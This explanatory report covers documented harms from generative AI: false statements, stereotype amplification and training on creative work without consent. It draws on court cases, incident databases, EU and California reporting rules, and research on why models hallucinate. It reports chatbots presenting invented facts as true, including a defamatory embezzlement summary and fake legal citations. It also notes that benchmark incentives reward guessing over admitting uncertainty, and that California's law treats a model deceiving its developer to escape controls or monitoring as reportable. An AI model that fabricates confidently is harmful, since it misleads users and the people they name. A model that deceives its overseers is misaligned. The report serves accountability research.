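# Documented harms from deployed generative AI: misinformation, bias amplification and creative work used without consent

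## What counts as a documented harm from a generative model

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training data. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example. Since such products came into public use, three complaints have recurred in court filings, academic studies and news coverage: models state falsehoods as fact, they exaggerate social stereotypes, and their developers trained them on creative work without the makers' consent. The evidence for these harms ranges in strength from a single news story to a tribunal ruling that ordered payment.

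### From training data to an output

The developer, the organisation that trains the model, first gathers a very large body of text, images or recordings. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they fit that material. A text model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes the resulting output as approximating the statistical distribution of the training data. Such output is often accurate, but next-token prediction by itself does not check whether it is true.

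Once a developer has trained a model, a deployer puts it into a product or service, such as a support chatbot on a shop's website. The developer and deployer may be the same organisation, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A user types a request, the model produces an output, and the user reads it, acts on it or passes it on. Third parties are people the model affects even though they did not build, deploy or use it, such as a person named in a false answer or an illustrator whose drawings went into the training data.

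The EU AI Act defines these roles slightly differently, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. It uses "provider" for the developer and adds "downstream provider" for a firm that integrates a model into its own system. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model and runs it under its own name can therefore be both provider and deployer.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents by who suffered and what went wrong. Most of the incidents harmed people, organisations or communities that had not been using the system, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that users were the usual victims. Most harms in the earlier analysis were not malicious, but Li and colleagues found deliberate misuse to be the most common single failure, present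 in 198 of their 499 cases. They attribute both contrasts to differences in how generative and older AI cause harm in the real world.

The three harms enter this chain at different points. False content arises at output and causes harm when someone uses it. In cases where lawyers filed AI-generated falsehoods in court, Li and colleagues recorded two failures, the model's invention and the user's failure to check it, and judged both necessary to the harm. Bias can enter through the data, training and the prompt. A request for "a CEO" doesn't specify sex or race, so the model supplies them from what it has learned. NIST adds that image models have trouble avoiding a stereotype even when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. The use of creative work without consent happens at collection, before any product exists.

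### Harm, hazard and incident

Li and colleagues define harm broadly, as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". For most official purposes that is too loose, and governments have worked towards something narrower through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its definitions appear in a paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm of one of four kinds:

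- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to any of these harms but has not done so. Reputational damage and misinformation both fall under rights violations. Both are hard to quantify. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD commentary on the definitions, acknowledges this for reputation but says a complete definition must cover such harms too.

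Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. The distinction owes much to *Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a Council of Europe report that treated the two as separate categories, distinguished by intent to harm. Under either definition, the intent is a person's. A chatbot's false answer is misinformation, and the same answer becomes disinformation if a user who knows it is false posts it to discredit a rival.

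### Four grades of documentation

Evidence for a harm can be a finding by a court or regulator, a quantitative audit, a developer's admission or a press report, listed roughly from strongest to weakest. The order is only rough because auditors can answer some questions that courts cannot.

A court hears both sides, can hold a party's silence against it, and gives reasons for its decision. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so even a firm finding is a judgment of probability. A ruling also covers only the parties to the case and the evidence they chose to bring. It can establish that one output was false and that it cost one person money, but it does not show how often the model errs. A ruling for the defendant does not necessarily mean the output was accurate, because a claim can fail for lack of damage even when nobody disputes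 that the output was false.

An audit measures how often a model produces a given kind of output. Researchers run a fixed set of prompts many times and count the results. The resulting rate applies to the version they tested and the prompts they picked, and the developer may have changed the model by the time they publish. An audit also counts outputs rather than consequences, so even if a model produces a thousand skewed portraits, any harm to people needs separate proof. NIST called the science of AI measurement generally immature and noted that outsiders can see little of the training data, which makes causes hard to trace.

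Companies that build or run a model can see logs, data and internal tests that nobody else can, and they have little reason to invent a fault in their own product. A company's admission of a fault is therefore good evidence that the fault occurred. It is weaker evidence of the fault's scale and cause, because the company decides what to disclose. A standing warning that a chatbot may make mistakes does not count as an admission, because it doesn't identify a fault in any particular answer, and the company can later cite it as a defence.

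Press reports are often the earliest record of a harm and sometimes the only one. A good report reproduces the output and names the people involved, which can prove that something happened, but it usually cannot show how common the problem is or whether lasting harm followed. Li and colleagues repeatedly had this difficulty. When the record left the outcome unclear, as with a chatbot that convinced its user to have a dog put down, they assumed the worst case. They also warn that journalists probably over-report sensational subjects such as deepfakes (fabricated or altered recordings and images of real people), that faults in data collection seldom become public, and that harms which build up over years have no single event to report. Public incident databases have the same gaps and also accept a wide range of submissions. For example, people are asked to submit cases to the AI Incident Database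 even when they doubt that the cases qualify.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small-claims case from British Columbia shows the whole chain, including one link that nobody could identify. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced rate for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply also linked to a page on which Air Canada stated that it would not consider such requests after travel.

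Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for 794.98 Canadian dollars and a return for 845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chat in February 2023. A representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

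In February 2024, Civil Resolution Tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the complaint in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The duty arose from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

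Air Canada mainly argued that it could not be held liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chat window. The airline also argued that the correct rule was available on the linked page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline's third argument relied on its contract terms, and failed because it did not produce them.

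The order came to $812.02: $650.88 in damages, the rest interest and tribunal fees. (The two fares add up to ten dollars more than the total Rivers worked from, so the award looks slightly low.)

Air Canada deployed the chatbot, Moffatt relied on it, and Air Canada paid. We don't know who built it. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. The screenshot would look the same if it came from a scripted program with one badly written line. The case is therefore poor evidence that a generative model invented a rule, but much better evidence about responsibility, because Rivers's reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot worked. Nobody raised the question of whether a deployer could recover its loss from an outside supplier.

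### Three hard cases

Frederick Riehl, an American journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. When Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, the summary was accurate. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open it. After repeated attempts, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. No such accusation existed, and Riehl knew that within an hour and a half, according to Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

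Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given what he knew and OpenAI's repeated warnings. Walters had no evidence of negligence, and he had admitted that he suffered no damage.

Under the OECD's definitions this is a hazard, a near miss documented in court. The false statement was arguably much worse than a misstated refund rule, but it didn't cause the loss of reputation that would have made it an incident. Whether the reader believed the output explains most of the difference from Moffatt's case, though perhaps not all of it. The Georgia court gave weight to the warnings, whereas Rivers saw no reason for a customer to double-check an airline's own website.

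The ruling in *Walters v OpenAI* leaves much unsettled about when developers are liable for a model's false statements. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the claim too weak to teach much about this, and observed that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, bringing them is pointless. The court did reject one broad theory, that releasing a model known to make errors is negligent in itself, because that would make the developer liable for every mistake however careful it had been. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the real test to come from cases in which people relied on the false statement or spread it widely. As users come to trust these products more, it becomes harder to hold that a reasonable reader would have disbelieved what one said.

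Suppose a user asks an image model for a hundred pictures of judges and gets almost nothing but white men. NIST reports that image models do under-represent women and racial minorities in such roles. No identifiable person has lost a job or a reputation, but the OECD wording does not require that. It covers harm to groups, and Perset and Aranda count people who merely share a characteristic as a group.

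It is harder to show that skewed output is a harm. NIST points out that harm presumes a baseline that the technology makes worse, and people disagree about the right baseline for disparities between groups. For pictures of judges, it could be the real share of women among judges, an equal share, or the share in the training data. NIST avoids the dispute by using only examples in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI at all. By that test, a hundred skewed pictures on one screen are at most a hazard. The same pictures in a country's textbooks and job advertisements would make a stronger case, and the phrase "series of events" in the OECD definition could cover them. Only an audit could detect the pattern, since any single picture of a male judge is unremarkable.

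A developer might copy a novel into its training data without the model ever reproducing a line of it. Perset and Aranda come close to addressing this case. They say that development can cause harm before deployment, and give the example of training on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. If the copying was unlawful, the incident was complete when the developer made the copy. NIST's entry on intellectual property mainly covers model outputs, so it would largely exclude this case.

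If the copying was lawful, it does not count as a breach on the OECD's list, even if the author never agreed to it. In the United States, such copying can be lawful under fair use, which permits some copying of protected works without permission, case by case. Li and colleagues can count the lack of consent because their definition of harm covers people's interests, and they list indiscriminate data collection, including collection without informed consent, as a failure in its own right. It contributed to 86 of their incidents. They declined to count the slow devaluation of human artists because they considered it too speculative to code from reports of single events.

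Proof is also harder to find than in the other two cases. There is no output to screenshot, so journalists and auditors have little to examine, and most developers do not disclose their specific data sources. The evidence is in the developer's records, which become public if the company publishes them, a court orders it to, or somebody leaks them.

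## Incident databases and reporting duties

Researchers who study harm from AI mostly draw on three public collections of cases: the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative; the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor; and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. All three cover every kind of AI, including driverless cars and face recognition, so generative models account for only part of each total.

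The databases differ widely in size. In mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident 1828, though the number of live records is probably a little lower because retired duplicates keep their numbers. In early December the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. AIAAIC's current size is less certain, but *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, used 1,478 of its entries.

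### How a case gets in

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides what to do with it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A bank employee who stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer meets that condition, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

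The database puts hazards and general patterns in a separate class called "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of such submissions that built up in the two years after launch because the database defines an incident as a specific event. A chatbot's false answer that nobody relied on is usually an issue too, so the embezzlement summary that Riehl never believed would probably not count as an incident.

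Editors check that a source supports the entry, but they do not investigate whether the source is right, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". They also add later lawsuits, regulators' findings and news stories to the existing entry, so one event normally has one entry however long the coverage lasts.

The OECD monitor uses software to find and classify incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, of which about 1,000 concern AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The same models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. A third model,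 o3-mini, checks whether the event matches any of the ten most similar entries already in the monitor. The OECD does not verify what the articles report.

Two features of this process inflate the total. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. One entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that the AI company Anthropic agreed to in 2025. The models also classify warnings as hazards. Of seventeen entries at the top of the list in early December, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings, advice or forecasts, including Elon Musk's statement in interviews that AI might wipe out humanity.

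AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. People compile the repository by hand from public sources and review each submission against a user guide. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites reports of controversies as well as harmful events, and takes particular interest in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public", as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), so a harm that stays private cannot qualify as an incident.

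Hazards explain only part of the gap between the totals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Even without the hazards, the OECD figure was more than six times as large. Automated collection finds many stories that no volunteer would submit, but it also splits some stories into several entries, and it is hard to tell how much each effect adds to the gap.

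Trackers can agree simply because they use the same records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the MIT AI Incident Tracker re-labels records from the AI Incident Database. The MIT tracker therefore cannot independently confirm those records.

### What 499 generative AI incidents contain

Li and colleagues pooled the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and manually removed incidents that did not involve generative AI. They left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and its definition is broader. For each of the 499 remaining incidents, two researchers recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people who were harmed, up to two types of harm, and every contributing failure. They trained together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to resolve every disagreement.

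The result was a list of 41 harms in 12 categories, along with 14 failure modes. A failure mode is a way in which a system, its makers or its users cause harm. The most common were malicious use (198 incidents), problematic data collection (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI where people had expected human work (80), and hallucination, in which a model presents a false or invented statement as fact (56). These figures overlap because one incident can involve several failures.

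Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, largely because of deliberate misuse. The largest category was harm to autonomy, typically impersonation by deepfake, and all but one of these cases harmed outsiders. Users were most often harmed by hallucination. They see an incentive problem, because the people who choose to use a model get the benefits, while outsiders bear much of the harm and have to sue or complain to get any remedy. Developers therefore have little reason to test for harm to outsiders unless somebody makes them.

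One coding rule may slightly exaggerate the pattern. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe. They judged severity partly by the size of the group affected, so a harm to society would tend to displace a harm to one user.

Text systems accounted for 219 incidents, images for 93, video for 76, audio for 49, and systems with several kinds of output for 62. Hallucination was common among the text systems, and malicious use was the most common problem in every other group. Li and colleagues also found a harm missing from earlier lists, which they called "overburdening ecosystems". Several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that their editors closed the online submission portals. This affected both editors and writers who had not used the model.

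### Why a count is not a rate

Press coverage probably favours deepfakes, and none of the three databases has a denominator for calculating rates, such as the number of answers or images that a system produced. The figures therefore don't show that malicious use is three and a half times as common as hallucination.

Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, numbered 1471 to 1618. At least 15 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 cases that the database grouped as political influence operations. Atherton (2026) explained in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election prompted a closer look at the local press. Atherton then searched for older cases that had received little or no attention abroad. The cluster shows that these events were reported in Kosovo, but not that Kosovo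 has more of them than its neighbours. A similar search in another small country might well produce a similar cluster.

The database added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton's earlier roundup, and 148 in the three months to July. The increase could reflect more harm, more journalism or more hours of editing, and the July batch included a good deal of older material. The OECD's monitor also counts more incidents per day than it used to, but they make up a smaller share of all AI news.

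The databases have other well-known distortions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, and that a single prolific submitter often supplies most of the reports on an incident. One such submitter said they stopped submitting reports when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), a review of the databases, found that 46.9% of the AIAAIC incidents were in the United States.

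Company rankings have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have huge numbers of users, and the databases over-represent large English-speaking firms. OpenAI could therefore rank above a rival even if OpenAI's models were safer per conversation.

### Harms without an event

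Incident databases require a single event, which affects the three harms in this report very differently. They record false statements that cause a visible problem. An invented citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if the lawyer catches it in a draft. There is also no record when a user believes a false answer and never learns it was false.

Incident databases are worse at capturing bias. Atherton and McGregor classify a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue, so an audit that finds a skew across thousands of generated portraits does not add to the incident count. A biased decision about a named job applicant could qualify as an incident if the applicant learned of it. In Li and colleagues' data, the failure mode closest to bias is poor-quality training data, which appears in 25 incidents and also covers data that is only unrepresentative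 or polluted.

Whether the use of creative work without consent counts as an incident depends on the database. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an incident merely because somebody collected data for AI training, since the AI system itself must help cause the harm. The OECD monitor does record such cases. When the Dutch data company Icecat sued OpenAI over Icecat's product database, the monitor listed the suit as an incident based on the allegation. Li and colleagues' category of problematic data collection does not settle the question, because it also covers personal data, and many of its cases were about privacy.

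Li and colleagues warned that slow harm has no single event to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about dependency and subtle persuasion. The problem also applies to an illustrator who loses a few commissions each year, or a reader whose view of an ethnic group shifts a little with each biased image. The absence of such cases from the databases is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare.

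### What companies must report

Companies have logs and complaints that journalists never see, and the law now requires some companies to report incidents to a government. The main requirements are in the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Developers of frontier models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train |
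| What | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
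| Start | 2 August 2026 in the original Act | 1 January 2026 |

In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In practice, this also delays the reporting duty in Article 73, which binds only the providers of high-risk systems. Article 55 already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites this duty as an early example of required reporting.

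A serious incident under the Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list resembles the OECD's but does not mention intellectual property or harm to communities. Of the three harms, bias is the most likely to be covered. Hiring is a high-risk use, so if a recruitment system rejected women unlawfully, its provider would have to report that. A general image generator that draws almost every judge as a white man is not a high-risk system, and neither is an airline's support chatbot that misstates a refund rule, so their providers would have nothing to report under Article 73.

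SB 53 covers even less of this ground. Its critical safety incidents are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
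- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A false biography, a skewed set of portraits or an unlicensed novel in the training data would not qualify as a reportable incident. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state is to publish anonymised, aggregated summaries from 2027, but these will be of little use for studying individual cases.

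### Reports from outside researchers

A researcher who finds a fault before it harms anyone has no incident to report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to report such faults, modelled on software security, where outsiders routinely report vulnerabilities and companies often pay for them. The paper calls these faults "flaws", a term that covers more than security vulnerabilities.

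Longpre and colleagues argue that outsiders may find flaws that a developer's limited number of testers miss, because outsiders include people with languages, professions and experiences that the company lacks. But many developers' terms of service restrict the testing that would reveal a flaw, so a researcher who reports one may risk a suspended account or a lawsuit. Models from different companies also often share flaws, so a private email to one developer leaves the others exposed. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommended a standard report form, disclosure programmes that give good-faith researchers legal protection, and a shared centre that passes each report to every company it concerns.

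Such a scheme would work particularly well for bias, because an audit can show that a system's outputs are skewed without identifying anyone who was harmed. It would help less with creative work used without consent, because an outsider can show that a model reproduces a protected text but usually cannot see what else the developer copied.

One objection is that somebody has to read each report, reproduce the fault and decide whether to fix it. OpenAI may be able to manage this work, but a small firm that runs a chatbot on another company's model may not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses both thresholds for mandatory reports and voluntary channels. A high threshold would at least limit the compulsory work to severe cases.

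Noise is a related problem. The OECD's software keeps only about 30 of every 1,000 AI news events it examines, even though journalists have already screened them. Reports from the public would probably be noisier. Many would describe the same fault, and some faults would never recur because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A standard form that records the prompt, the model version and the number of attempts would help, but a person would still need to review the reports.

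Companies worry most about confidentiality. In a June 2026 note for the AI Incident Database, McGregor pointed to liability as a reason corporations had not contributed to a shared record of incidents, because a claim for damages needs a harm and an incident report documents one. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub inspired partly by US aviation's confidential reporting system. Confidentiality would probably bring in more reports. However, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that if incident records stay inside companies, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold anyone to account. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour a combination of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, which would not leave disclosure entirely to the companies.

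When publishing a flaw would help an attacker, there is good reason to wait, at least until the developer has had time to fix it. That reason is much weaker when an image model produces biased pictures or a chatbot falsely accuses real people of crimes, since publishing those faults helps an attacker very little.

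## False statements made by chatbots

A chatbot's false answers usually read like its true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and year.

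Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text, which inevitably leaves out many facts. In post-training, developers adjust the model to give more useful answers. This stage could train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, but the tests developers use to compare models favour guessing.

### Facts without a pattern

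A model can learn spelling rules from some words and apply them to others. But it can't work out a person's birthday if the training text doesn't contain it, because nothing in the person's name or career determines the date.

To show that this must lead to false output, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

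$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

In this formula, err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_sort is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

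The size of the problem depends on how many facts are rare. The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of your bird sightings in a forest are of species you have seen only once, then roughly a fifth of your future sightings will probably be of species you haven't seen at all. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears just once, about a fifth of later birthday questions will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. A calibrated model imitates text in which people state dates, so it will state a date for these people too, and that date will nearly always be wrong.

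For birthdays, with *s* as the share of once-only facts and *N* as the number of training examples, the guarantee is

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, a model trained on 100 million examples must get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, because the theorem gives a weaker bound for smaller samples.

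The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real training text contains many and models repeat some of them, so actual error rates may be higher. Other mistakes occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process chunks of words instead of letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly counted one.

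*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods as hallucinations, which is closer to what users care about.

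Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be a poor model of human language, and pretraining is meant to produce a good one.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy even when *p* is only 1 in 365.

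Now suppose the test takes away three points for each error. A guess earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. At 90% confidence, answering gains 0.6 of a point on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence *t*. (The paper itself gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this looks like a slip, since 2 corresponds to 67%.)

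Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for answering "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They want benchmark maintainers to penalize wrong answers and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. They argue that extra tests for hallucination won't help much while a model that always guesses still outscores one that abstains when uncertain on all the tests that developers advertise.

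This part of the explanation has weaker support than the theorem. It is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment showing that a model guesses less when a developer changes the scoring. They do reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. That fits their account, though other features of post-training could have the same effect. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and any single developer has some interest in attributing the problem to benchmarks used across the field.

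### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model cannot search the web and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

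The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This fraction excludes correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so "guessing rate" is a better name. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrongly presented the figure as the share of factual questions on which Google's model hallucinates. Voss also reported that the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of the total.

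The guessing rates in autumn 2026 were:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% | November |

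Artificial Analysis published the October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting made a large difference for Gemini 4 Carbon, which guessed 11% of the time at high effort but only about 4% at medium.

A model can have the best overall score and still guess a lot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% correct and a score of 67, which means that about 12% of its answers were wrong, more than half of the questions it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Argon got only 48% right but 2% wrong. Which model is more useful depends on how serious an error is. With one point off per error, Fable is far ahead. With three points off, as in the example above, they would be almost level, at 43 and 42, if neither changed its answers.

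OpenAI's models have improved, though unevenly. GPT-5 guessed 81% of the time in the 2025 paper. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy also rose by four points. The rate for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was higher, at 59%. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, but this is unlikely to explain the increase, because GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed.

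The low rates for Google's models support the claim that hallucination isn't inevitable. The high rates suggest that telling a model to abstain when unsure is often not enough. None of the rates in the table is an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads its users, because the test questions are hard ones, filtered by trying them on leading models, while ordinary users ask many easier questions and often have web search switched on.

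### Invented citations in court

Chatbots that search real documents before answering hallucinate less, but they still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that search this way hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Such errors are particularly easy to find in legal citations, because a judge or an opponent can check whether a case exists, and courts publish their findings.

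In Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned these, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, he found bad faith mainly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record.

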